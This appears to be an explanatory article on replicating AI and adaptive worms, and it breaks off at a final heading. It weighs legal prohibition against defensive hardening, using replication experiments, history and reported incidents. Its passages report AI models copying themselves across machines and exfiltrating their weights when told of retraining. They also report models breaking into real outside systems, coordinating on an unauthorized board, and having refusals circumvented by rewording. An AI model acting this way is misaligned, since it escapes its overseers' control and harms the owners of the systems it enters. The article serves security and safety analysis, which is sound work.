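# Prohibition and defensive hardening as strategies against replicating AI

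## Replicating AI and the two ways of guarding against it

A replicating AI is a system that can set up working copies of itself on other machines without a person's help. People who work on AI safety worry about such systems because stopping a program that keeps copying itself requires finding and removing every copy, whereas an operator can switch off a program that runs in one known place. Researchers have made such systems work in laboratories since 2025, mostly against easy targets. Anthropic, an AI company, acknowledged in October 2026 that no complete malicious program of this kind had yet appeared, according to *AI蠕虫带来网络安全新挑战，或能自主部署、复制并在智能设备间传播* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

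The two strategies against replicating AI are prohibition and defensive hardening. Prohibition means outlawing the building or release of replicating software or AI and prosecuting those who break the law. Hardening means making machines, networks and online services harder to enter and spread through, whoever the attacker is. A government can pursue both at once, and the dispute is over how much protection each gives.

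### Worms, vulnerabilities and patches

A worm, an older relative of replicating AI, is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. A virus is attached to a file and needs a user to open it, as the security specialist Wang Liejun explained to Zhang. The other terms are easiest to learn from an invented example.

For example, a chain of garden centers might have forty office computers, all running a stock-keeping program that listens on the network for updates from other branches. If an update is too long, a bug in the program lets it overflow the memory set aside for it, and the computer runs the excess as instructions. This bug is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use. An attacker who finds it can write a message whose excess gives them control of the computer, and this method is called an exploit. The attacker can then build the exploit into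 a worm, a program that looks for other computers with the same software from each one it infects, sends them the same message and installs itself on them without anyone having to click on anything.

Suppose the attacker finds the flaw in February, before the software's maker knows about it. On March 1 a customer reports it. On March 20 the maker publishes a patch, an update that repairs the flaw, and on April 3 the garden centers' only technician installs it. Until March 20 the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that attackers can use it and no patch exists. The next two weeks are the patch gap, the time between a patch's release and its installation on a given machine. This period carries its own risk, because attackers can learn where to look from the public notice that comes with the patch. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses "zero-day" more narrowly,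 for a flaw the maker has not heard of, and "n-day" for the flaw from then on. For comparing defenses, the patch's release is the better dividing line, because the garden centers are no safer on March 19 than they were in February.

This worm stops working at the garden centers on April 3, because it has only one way in. A worm steered by an AI model might find the stock program repaired and instead try the security camera that still has its factory password. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such an "adaptive worm" and ran it inside a closed test network. They contrast the fixed list of attacks that an ordinary worm's author chooses in advance with the attacks that the model works out on the spot for each machine. Patching one flaw leaves an adaptive worm free to look for others.

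Adaptive worms and replicating AI overlap but are not the same. The term "adaptive worm" describes how a program gets into a computer. An AI system that copies itself to a server it rented with a stolen credit card has replicated without breaking into a computer, so it is hardly a worm.

### Two forms of replicating AI

A replicating AI system has two main parts. The first is the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with this file and enough computing power can run the model. The second is a much smaller set of agent files, consisting of the program that lets the model type commands and read the results, and the text that describes its task.

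*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) counts an AI system as having replicated only if the copy is running, can do everything the original can (including making further copies), and does not need the original to keep running. Copying the files is therefore not enough. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) has a similar definition and lists what must move to the new machine: the weights, the application code and the software environment they run in.

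The first form of replicating AI meets that standard in full. It carries its weights with it, or downloads them again from a public site, and runs them on the machines it takes over. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe the weights as becoming part of the malware's cargo. The natural choice for such a worm is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents moved about 119 gigabytes for the larger of the open-weight models tested. Most successful runs copied the file directly from the attacking machine, but in some the agent realized, unprompted, that it could download the same weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models. No company can shut the worm off. As Guan and colleagues note, refusals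 and usage limits on commercial AI services don't affect it, because it uses no commercial service.

The second form leaves the weights where they are. The agent copies only its own files, which can be as small as 50 kilobytes of text, and each copy keeps calling a hosted model, which runs on its provider's computers and is used over the internet. This is far easier than copying the weights, but the provider can stop the original and all its copies together by shutting off access. Pan and colleagues left most hosted models out of their tests for this reason. However, the same agent files can often work with a different company's model, so cutting off one account, or even one provider, may only make the agent switch to another.

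Mixed forms exist too. The worm that Guan and colleagues built installed a model wherever it captured a powerful graphics processor, and its copies on weaker devices sent their queries to those captured machines. In the tests by Air and colleagues, hosted models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model instead. Strictly speaking, they installed a different model rather than copying themselves, but this makes little difference to a defender because the installed model can keep running without the one that installed it.

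Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models have to run in data centers, where their developers can watch them and shut them down. Small open-weight models, however, can run where nobody watches them.

### What a replicator needs

Whichever form it takes, a replicator has to obtain four things, in this order.

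1. A way into a machine. This can be an exploit, a factory password or a stolen login. It can also be money: *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts earning funds and acquiring computing resources among the parts of autonomous replication. A rented server has no lock to pick, so no patch will keep a paying customer out.
2. Computing power. Air and colleagues ran their larger model on two data-center chips that rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and two smaller ones on a single chip at $1 to $2. The file-copying form needs almost nothing on the machine itself, only steady access to a hosted model.
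3. A working copy. The replicator must transfer its files, install whatever software is missing, start the model and then start the agent program. This is fiddly work, and many attempts die here.
4. Time before removal. A copy that a technician wipes after ten minutes has probably produced nothing.

The time it takes to detect an intruder is best judged against the speed of copying. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while an industry figure they cite puts the median company's detection time at 10 days. This comparison somewhat overstates the attacker's advantage, since the experimenters gave the agent its target and a real replicator would have to search for one. But it shows why a single measure should combine how fast an AI copies itself with how long the copies survive.

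That number is the reproduction number, R, borrowed from the study of epidemics: the average number of further machines that one infected machine infects before someone cleans it or cuts it off. In the simplest case

R = k × T

where k is the number of new machines a copy takes per day and T is the number of days it survives. A copy that takes one machine every two days and lasts ten days has an R of 5, and the outbreak grows. If defenders find it within a day, R falls to 0.5 and the outbreak dies out. Making entry ten times harder does exactly the same. (The formula assumes plenty of weak machines within reach; as they run out, k falls by itself.) A slow replicator can therefore still be a serious one. Zhou and Freeman think that one built on small models may take days to double, yet would be hard to shut down, because it has no central point that anyone could switch off.

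### What each strategy acts on

Prohibition comes in an early and a late form. The early form is a ban on building replicating AI. Several international statements already list self-replication as one of a few "red lines" for AI, as Pan and colleagues recount, though such statements have no means of enforcement. Company policy has recently moved the other way. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework no longer holds back a release over this capability, and Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped it from the thresholds that require a particular level of safeguards.

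The late form of prohibition allows people to build a replicator but punishes them for releasing it. Guan and colleagues built a working adaptive worm to study it, locked it in an isolated network and withheld the code. Air and colleagues built a replicating agent for similar reasons and published their whole experimental setup. A strict ban on building would apply to both teams, while a law against releasing a replicator onto other people's machines would apply to neither unless it also counted publishing the code as release.

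Hardening covers patching, barriers and control of computing power. Patching repairs known flaws. Barriers limit what an intruder can reach when a patch is missing. In 张, for example, Wang advises households to close ports that need not face the internet and to keep smart appliances on a separate network from office computers. Control of computing power includes compute access controls, which are rules and technical checks on who may use large amounts of computing power, and for what. Some of these rules would be laws, which makes them harder to distinguish from prohibition, but they count as hardening because they put an obstacle in front of every customer, whereas prohibition threatens an offender with a penalty afterwards.

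| What the replicator needs | Prohibition | Hardening |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A way into a machine | No direct effect | Patches, changed passwords, closed ports, identity checks on people who rent servers |
| Computing power | Little effect once copies run on stolen machines | Compute access controls; providers closing accounts |
| A working copy | Early form: fewer ready-made replicators to adapt | Alarms on very large file transfers and on models that start up where none should be |
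| Time before removal | Arrests can stop a person who keeps repairing the replicator, while its copies run on | Detection, isolation of infected machines, clean-up |

The prohibition column has few entries because a ban acts mostly before the first copy exists. A ban lowers the number of outbreaks that start, and hardening lowers R in each of them. If R stays above 1, a single release can be enough for a large outbreak, so a ban alone would have to stop nearly everyone. If R is below 1, each release dies out after reaching an average of 1/(1 − R) machines, including the first, which is two machines when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. Reducing the number of releases is still worthwhile in that case, since even ten machines matter if they are hospital computers, but the defense no longer depends on everyone obeying the ban.

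### Three ways of getting loose

How much a ban can do depends heavily on how the first copy gets out.

Someone may release a replicating AI on purpose. Air and colleagues separate a system's propensity to replicate from its capability, and a deliberate release needs only the capability, because the person instructs the system to replicate. Possible culprits range from hobbyist hackers to the states with the strongest hacking forces. Halstead and Righetti, drawing on a small survey, put the number of hobbyists at around a million and the number of such states at about five. The threat of prison could deter many of the hobbyists but would have very little effect on a state.

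Replicating AI may also escape by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed a mishap that shows how this could happen, although it involved break-ins and not replication. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment online. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Punishing release would do little to prevent such accidents because nobody intends them, though the prospect of liability might make a laboratory check that its test environments are offline. A ban on building replicating AI would do more, at least among laboratories that obey the law, because they would have no such AI to release by accident.

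A model may also act on its own initiative. According to the news site Common Dreams, it had emerged days before Anthropic's disclosure that an OpenAI model autonomously broke into two outside companies. Unlike in Anthropic's incident, the model used a zero-day to reach the internet. Laws don't deter a model, so prohibition can only bind the company that trains and runs it. Hardening applies as it does against a human attacker, except that it has to begin in the developer's own network, where the replicator starts. According to Air and colleagues, a large hosted model in this position would also have to get its weights out, or recreate them, and then find hardware big enough to run them.

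Hardening works without anyone needing to know which of these happened, but it faces two objections. First, AI may spread faster than people can patch. Guan and colleagues warn that a worm able to turn public notices of flaws into attacks within days could outpace many, perhaps most, organizations. Second, defenders may not get the strongest AI first, or their head start may be too short. Several of the people Halstead and Righetti surveyed doubted that even four months would be enough.

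## How far AI replication has come in experiments

Both objections depend on how well AI can replicate today. The evidence comes from a few experiments since late 2024, and in each the researchers did part of the work for the AI.

### Copying without breaking in

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first striking result in December 2024. They tested two open-weight models. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, set up a running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and Qwen2.5, with 72 billion, did so in 90%. (A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that make it up.) Neither model was among the strongest of its day. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary from a few weeks later, the study had some statistical gaps, and the copies ran on a separate filesystem, which is not necessarily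 a separate computer.

In March 2025 Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, reported tests of 32 AI systems. Eleven could replicate, and the smallest model that did so had 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues point out that the agents in this work already had access to the place where the copy would go. The work tested whether agents could install software, which is much less than a worm has to do.

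The same year, Black, Stickland and colleagues split replication into four parts in *RepliBench*: obtaining resources, exfiltrating the weights from the developer, installing them on new machines, and staying there. They tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 20 families. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% in 15 of the families when given ten attempts at each task. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat, but that these abilities were improving fast. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

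Scores on separate tasks overstate a model's ability to replicate, because replication requires completing every step in sequence. A model that succeeds at each of four steps 80% of the time completes all four only about 41% of the time.

### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps in May 2026. Their basic setup was two simulated machines on an isolated network. One ran the agent, and the other ran a website with a single planted flaw that was easy to exploit. The researchers prompted the agent to break into the second machine and install a working model there. A run counted as a success if the installed model answered a query. The team did more than a thousand runs with different models, flaws and prompt wordings.

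The headline figure is a rise from 6% to 81% within a year across three releases of Claude Opus, all of which had to install an open-weight Qwen model instead of their own weights. The stage-by-stage counts are more informative.

| Model and release date | Runs without a refusal | Took control of the target | Moved the weights across | Installed model answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 (6%) |
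| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

The oldest of the three models already broke in every time. The improvement over those nine months came in moving a very large file and getting the copied model to start. Claude may well have become better at hacking too, but the rise from 6% to 81% is not evidence of that, because these targets were too easy to show it.

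The percentages also exclude runs in which the model refused. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused 4 times in 40. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused 46 times in 82, so its reported success rate of 33% falls to 15% if every run is counted. Refusals were not a dependable safeguard. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second, and 78% of the time at the third stage. Air and colleagues also found that rewording the task could get around refusals.

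The open-weight results matter more than Claude's for a replicator that carries its own weights. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), the same rate as GPT-5.4. A Qwen model with more than four times as many parameters succeeded in 19%. The older 35-billion-parameter model never produced a working copy, while its successor of the same size did so in 13% of runs.

The team also tested whether a copy could make further copies. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first jump to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, with a different flaw to exploit each time. They then moved from the simulated setup to rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. One prompt started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine, and it reached the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention, or about 54 minutes per jump, before the researchers stopped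 it. This single demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but not how often one would work.

The targets had none of the usual protections, such as a website firewall or software that watches for intruders. Each one stored the login details for its underlying machine in a place the website could access, which real sites rarely do. Every machine had suitable graphics processors, and the agent knew the name of its target. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside experiments is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped, a step they did not test.

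### Spreading through a whole network

In a study published in June 2026, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and the University of Cambridge tested a worm that had to look for its own targets. Their test network imitated a company's, with 33 virtual machines, including servers, workstations and small connected devices, running many versions of Linux and Windows. The worm started on one machine and had no information about the network's layout or security flaws. An open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on a single data-center graphics processor, directed its actions. The team ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each.

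On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 flaws, gained full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and started a copy of itself on 20.4 of them, or 61.8% of the network. (Guan and colleagues report that it exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. Their figure seems to be a share of the 31.3 flaws instead.) The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations.

The worm gained control in 44% of its individual attempts. In two thirds of the failures, it had chosen a workable attack but written faulty code for it. It got as far as it did through repeated attempts. When one copy stopped attacking a machine, another came back later and tried something else, and the copies shared the passwords they found. A low success rate per attempt is therefore little reassurance when attempts cost the attacker nothing and nobody is tracking them.

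The worm spread more slowly than ordinary worms because the model had to answer hundreds of queries for each target. It took about five days to reach half the network, or roughly one new machine every seven hours across all copies. Unlike an epidemic in its early days, the worm did not spread faster as it made more copies, probably because it infected the easy machines first, leaving the harder ones for later.

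Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. When the worm received the published information about these flaws while running, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This result bears directly on how long defenders can wait to install a patch.

The test conditions favored the worm. Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw. There was no antivirus software, no active firewall and no one responding to alarms, and every machine could reach every other, which the researchers call a worst case. They also wrote special tools for packing up the worm and launching it elsewhere, because the model kept making mistakes when it tried this unaided. With these tools, the worm replicated onto 88% of the machines it had captured.

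Finally, in the main runs the worm's model ran on a shared pool of graphics processors outside the test network, so the worm did not have to install the model on captured machines as it spread. The team tested installation separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The five-day figure may therefore be too short for a worm that starts with one captured processor, where its queries would have to queue.

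### Replication on cheap devices

All these experiments used data-center hardware. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, at Anthropic, studied whether a replicator could instead run on devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

The first test was whether a small model could get a model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. An ordinary worm lacks this adaptability because its author has to prepare it for each kind of device in advance.

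Next they ran a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each held part of it, Nolan reports. Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). If a worm on this hardware needed 300 queries for each target, in line with the "hundreds" in the Toronto tests, and wrote 200 tokens in answer to each query, it would spend nearly two days on every target, successful or not. That fits the doubling time of days that Zhou and Freeman expect.

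One box can run only a much weaker model than fifteen boxes can together. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a model with 1 billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one of the TV boxes has. Saxton gave the model three household devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

In the Anthropic experiment that came closest to a worm, researchers used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one and instructed it to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer managed many of the steps but had trouble carrying them out in sequence. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. It was the only open-weight model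 to complete the whole cycle, though Zhou and Freeman say that stronger models can do so too.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) describes these as simplified tests with some security steps removed. The machines had an open port that required no login, so the researchers treat the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small to run it. The worm therefore depended on a machine it had not captured and could not have copied itself to.

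Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon after. The Dispute Index notes that they call the date a rough estimate. Such replicators could arrive later than forecast because the trend comes from a test on unsecured devices, and a small model could reach the forecast level on that test but still fail against devices with passwords. They could also arrive sooner, because small models did better when they could leave notes for later copies. Nolan reports that success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, so a replicator might improve as it spreads, without anyone training a better model.

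### Models that left their test environments

In the experiments above, people told the AI to replicate. The evidence is mixed on whether a model would try without being told. Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. They also cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Both results required carefully arranged situations. The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

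The incidents of mid-2026 were not staged. In one of them, OpenAI's agents hacked the model library Hugging Face over several days and coordinated on an unauthorized shared message board. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining what the models had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee, was under contract to METR.

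Anthropic's incidents had a more ordinary cause, the misconfigured test environment described earlier. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts of its models' work. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found four incidents in all and nothing else of similar or worse severity. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. Axios reported that in both companies' incidents, the models ran without the extra safeguards that protect the public versions.

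These were break-ins and can hardly be called replication, but they matter here because nobody had planted the flaws. At least some AI agents can evidently get into systems that somebody is trying to protect, which the Palisade and Toronto results leave open. However, the agents in these break-ins ran on large hosted models, which would have great trouble taking their weights along. The models that have carried their own weights from machine to machine have done so only against targets that researchers prepared.

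### Why some security experts advise against alarm

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected to Anthropic's work within a day. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote, "and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." Nolan reports that Kurtzer objected because the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and the machines required no login.

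The objection about orders is the weakest of these, because someone who releases a worm on purpose will give it the same orders. It counts only against claims that AI will escape by its own choice. The missing login is a fair criticism of the success rate, and Zhou and Freeman concede it. The separate server is also a problem, because a worm whose copies are all directed by one outside server falls short of Pan and colleagues' standard, which requires independent copies, and defenders could stop it by finding the server. The Dispute Index records similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, viewed the work more favorably, as a reminder to watch for thresholds in what AI can do.

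The Palisade experiment drew a different complaint from O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*: "Malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades." He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet done this in the wild with local language models. He also noted that the researchers had planted the security flaws themselves. The experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about AI getting out of control than about criminals using agents to automate existing hacking techniques.

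That ordering of the dangers is sensible for now, but O'Reilly's argument falls short by treating all copying as the same. Earlier worms also copied themselves, and some could try several attacks, but only from a preset list, whereas the worm in Toronto could devise new ones.

### What the experiments have not shown

None of these experiments yields a realistic reproduction number. They come close to measuring how fast a copy spreads (k), but only under conditions that favor the worm, and they don't measure how long a copy survives (T) because no defender was removing copies.

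The Toronto figures allow a rough guess at how quickly defenders would have had to remove copies. Over the five days the outbreak took to reach half the network, each copy captured on average one new machine every two to three days. At that average rate, removing every copy within two days would have kept R below 1. The first copies spread faster because the easy targets were still available, so stopping the outbreak at the start would have required faster removal. On a network with hardened machines and barriers between departments, k would be lower and defenders would have more time, but how much more is unknown.

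The Decoder reports that Palisade has published a simulator that projects how far its agents would get if they could hack and spread as effectively in the real world as they did in tests. That assumption covers most of what remains untested: finding the few vulnerable machines among many secure ones, getting past software that watches for intruders, and keeping access after somebody notices. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would help their worm hide, which made it conspicuous, but a criminal would include such features. They intend to release their test network, without the worm, so that other researchers can try defenses in it. Adding a few defenders who clean up infected machines would be a good way to start measuring T.

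## Why large worm outbreaks became rare after 2005

No experiment has yet tested a replicating AI against working defenses, but ordinary worms have faced such defenses for more than twenty years. Large worm outbreaks were common until 2004 and have been rare since. If hardening caused the drop, the drop is the best historical evidence that the strategy works.

### How solid the decline is

*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that did exceptional economic damage. Halstead and Righetti analyzed an earlier version of the list, which had 21 events, and classed 17 of them as worms.

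| Period | Major worms | Spread by email only | Could spread without a user's action | Clearly launched for money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1999–2004 | 13 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 2005–2008 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2009–2023 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

(Email worms usually needed somebody to open an attachment, so they were worms only in a loose sense.)

Thirteen large worms appeared in six years, more than two a year, but only four appeared in the next nineteen, about one every five years. The attackers also changed. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of the early worms to individual hackers, five of them only tentatively. Organized groups or states launched all four later worms. The two since 2009, WannaCry and NotPetya, both appeared in 2017. WannaCry came from North Korea and encrypted files for ransom. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, and it made files unrecoverable.

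An event is on the list if it hit a "significant" number of companies and a public estimate of the damage exceeded $800 million. More than 25 companies is definitely enough, and more than ten plausibly is. Worms without a large published estimate are therefore left out, and many of the estimates are poor. Johansmeyer collected 93 of them from 20 sources, several of which were web articles ranking the most expensive viruses in history. The FBI estimated the damage from the Melissa worm of 1999 at $80 million, but Johansmeyer set that figure aside as an outlier and chose $1.3 billion. Melissa would not be on the list if the FBI's figure had been used. Halstead and Righetti think the dataset's figures for two email worms, $65 billion for SoBig and $67 billion for MyDoom, are far too high.

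Much of the steep fall in total damage may come from estimates that one security firm, mi2g, published in the early 2000s. Critics accused the firm of spreading fear. Johansmeyer relied on its figures to choose the damage estimates for Klez, Swen, SoBig and MyDoom, and those four worms account for more than half of the damage on the entire list. Constant exaggeration would not create a false decline, and Halstead and Righetti found no reason to think that exaggeration had changed over the years, but mi2g's estimates may be one.

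The number of infected machines is a better guide. ILOVEYOU reached about 50 million systems in 2000 and Klez about 7 million in 2001, while WannaCry reached about 230,000. Some early worms were small (Mimail infected about 21,000 machines), but enough were large that the decline is probably real. Halstead and Righetti reach the same conclusion, though they call the dataset weak evidence.

### What Microsoft changed

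In 2003 Microsoft began changing Windows and its email products, partly in response to worms. That year it introduced SmartScreen, a mail filter that Microsoft said was blocking more than 90% of spam by 2004. It also began releasing patches on a regular schedule. In 2004 it turned on automatic updates by default in Windows XP, its main desktop system at the time, and the share of users with up-to-date systems reportedly rose from 5% to 90%.

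That last change is large enough to stop some worms completely, though it has no effect on worms that use a zero-day. Suppose a worm uses a flaw that Microsoft has already patched and picks its targets at random. Before the change, 95 of every 100 machines it tried would have been vulnerable, and afterwards only ten. The number of machines each copy takes per day (k) falls by a factor of 9.5, which lowers an R of 9 to just under 1. A worm with an R of 50 would still spread, but it would run out of machines much sooner.

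In August 2004, a large Windows XP update called Service Pack 2 turned on the built-in firewall by default. The firewall blocked unsolicited incoming connections. It would have stopped the Sasser worm, which had spread that spring by connecting directly to a flawed part of Windows. Automatic updates and the firewall reached users at about the same time, so the yearly counts cannot show how much each contributed.

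The timing fits this explanation. The list has no worms for 2005 or 2006, but a gap that short means little, since 2002 is blank too. The eight-year gap from 2009 to 2016 is harder to attribute to luck. The main exception is Conficker, which infected about ten million machines in 2008 without any action by their users. Even if 90% of machines are up to date, the remaining 10% can be enough for a very large outbreak.

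The decline was steepest among email worms, which also points to hardening. Nine of the thirteen early worms spread only by email, compared with one of the four later ones. Mail filtering would explain this difference, but a change in the law would not, because a law against worms applies equally to those that arrive by email and those that attack a network connection. However, the later period has only four worms, and one or two more email worms would have greatly weakened the pattern.

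In the WannaCry outbreak of 2017, older and newer versions of Windows faced the same worm under the same laws. WannaCry spread with EternalBlue, an exploit that the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency, had built by 2012, three years before Windows 10 came out. Unpatched copies of Windows 10 contained the same underlying flaw, but the exploit in WannaCry did not work on them, and nearly all of the victims ran older versions. Neither policing nor a change in criminals' habits can explain that difference. But within weeks researchers had adapted EternalBlue to run on Windows 10, the kind of adjustment an adaptive worm would try to make by itself. NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could enter even fully patched machines by collecting passwords from the memory of a computer it already controlled and logging in with them.

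### Whether worms became harder to write

If hardening worked, malware should have become harder to write. A 2018 study by Calleja and colleagues, which Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated that the average effort needed to develop a piece of malware rose from about one person-month in 2000 to about ten in 2018. It estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks, Sasser two person-months and MyDoom eight. Halstead and Righetti think the parts of WannaCry and NotPetya, including the exploits, took state-level hackers at least a person-year.

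This evidence is weaker than it looks because Calleja and colleagues inferred effort from the source code, so a longer program counts as more work whatever the reason for its length. A gang that adds features for robbing bank customers also writes more code, even though no defense forced it to. MyDoom was already close to the 2018 average in 2004, and it still spread to about half a million machines.

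The history of exploits is more persuasive. A large worm needs an exploit that takes full control of a widely used system over the network, without the user doing anything. Halstead and Righetti call this an "elite exploit". EternalBlue was enough by itself, but newer systems confine programs to small compartments, so an attacker today would probably need a chain of three or four exploits for the same result. Prices have also gone up. Crowdfense, which buys exploits and resells them to governments, offered at most $3 million for one in 2019 and now offers up to $7 million. Part of that increase may only mean that a break-in has become more valuable. But prices would probably not stay in the millions if ordinary hackers could write such exploits, since perhaps a million hobbyists and tens of thousands of professionals would like the money.

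### Profit, prosecution and missing data

Perhaps criminals found better ways to make money. The WannaCry worm's payment addresses received only about $250,000. In targeted attacks, North Korea stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. Worm operators also have to negotiate many small ransoms, and their worms spread to countries whose governments they don't want to provoke.

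The attackers who disappeared were individuals who wanted to break things or show off their skill. Only one of the thirteen early worms was clearly launched for money, and two more may have been, compared with three of the four since. If profit explained the decline, we would expect roughly the opposite, with worms launched for money fading first. Some of the hobbyists may have taken well-paid security jobs instead, but one bored hobbyist in a million would be enough to start an outbreak. Hardening better explains why none has done so. Profit does help explain why skilled criminal groups have launched no large worm since 2008.

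Fear of prosecution should have deterred hackers most where the police pursue them, so worms should have kept coming from countries that tolerate hackers. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, yet the list contains no worm by a criminal group from Russia or anywhere else after 2008. Fear did influence some attackers after they had released a worm. The gang behind Conficker never used it for a major attack, and the author of EternalRocks, a 2017 worm that used seven leaked NSA tools, shut it down within weeks of the first press reports. People whom the law deterred from releasing a worm at all left no evidence, so the effect could be larger than it appears.

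Missing data could also create the appearance of a decline. If so, there should be many medium-sized worms since 2005 whose cost nobody estimated, and there are some. The list omits EternalRocks and Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices in 2016 by trying factory passwords. Johansmeyer accepts that the list may be incomplete.

But people kept publishing damage figures. Seven of the 24 events on the current list date from 2013 or later, and five of those were not worms. The five include a ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, an American medical payments company, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike. If a worm had infected 50 million machines in 2012, somebody would surely have estimated the damage. So although worms like Mirai can be missing from the data, an outbreak like ILOVEYOU would probably have been recorded.

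### Why the comparison is not a clean test

Hardening and law enforcement advanced at the same time. The Convention on Cybercrime, the first international treaty against computer crime, came into force in July 2004, a month before Microsoft released Service Pack 2. Comparing the years before and after 2004 therefore cannot separate their effects. The comparisons between email and network worms, and between Windows 10 and older systems, separate them better because the same law applied to both groups in each comparison.

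On April 14, 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools. WannaCry followed on May 12 and NotPetya on June 27, after more than eight years without a major worm. Laws, profits and Windows had hardly changed in those few weeks, but anyone could now download an elite exploit. Halstead and Righetti call this a natural experiment and conclude that a lack of such exploits had been the main thing holding worms back.

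That conclusion supports hardening if hardening is what made the exploits scarce. But Russia or North Korea may already have had comparable exploits and been saving them for spying, since an exploit loses most of its value once a worm reveals it. The leaked exploits were already public, so they were no longer worth saving. Halstead and Righetti are unsure which explanation is right, but think that under either one, elite exploits were scarce even for states. The leak also revealed a second obstacle, the difficulty of turning an exploit into an effective worm. Hobbyists could download the same files, but none produced a worm as damaging as WannaCry before most machines had the patch, and WannaCry itself was full of errors.

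This history is less reassuring about replicating AI than the falling number of outbreaks suggests. Hardening seems to have worked largely by making good exploits rare, and according to Halstead and Righetti, AI models became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026. The same models may also help with the rest of the worm, the part the hobbyists failed at in 2017. And an AI-steered worm may not need an elite exploit. Expert reviewers suggested to Halstead and Righetti that it could combine many weaker exploits instead, which is close to what the Toronto worm did on its test network. Automatic updates and firewalls would still reduce the number of machines such a worm could reach, but defense would depend on them more.

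### Whether the decline has lasted

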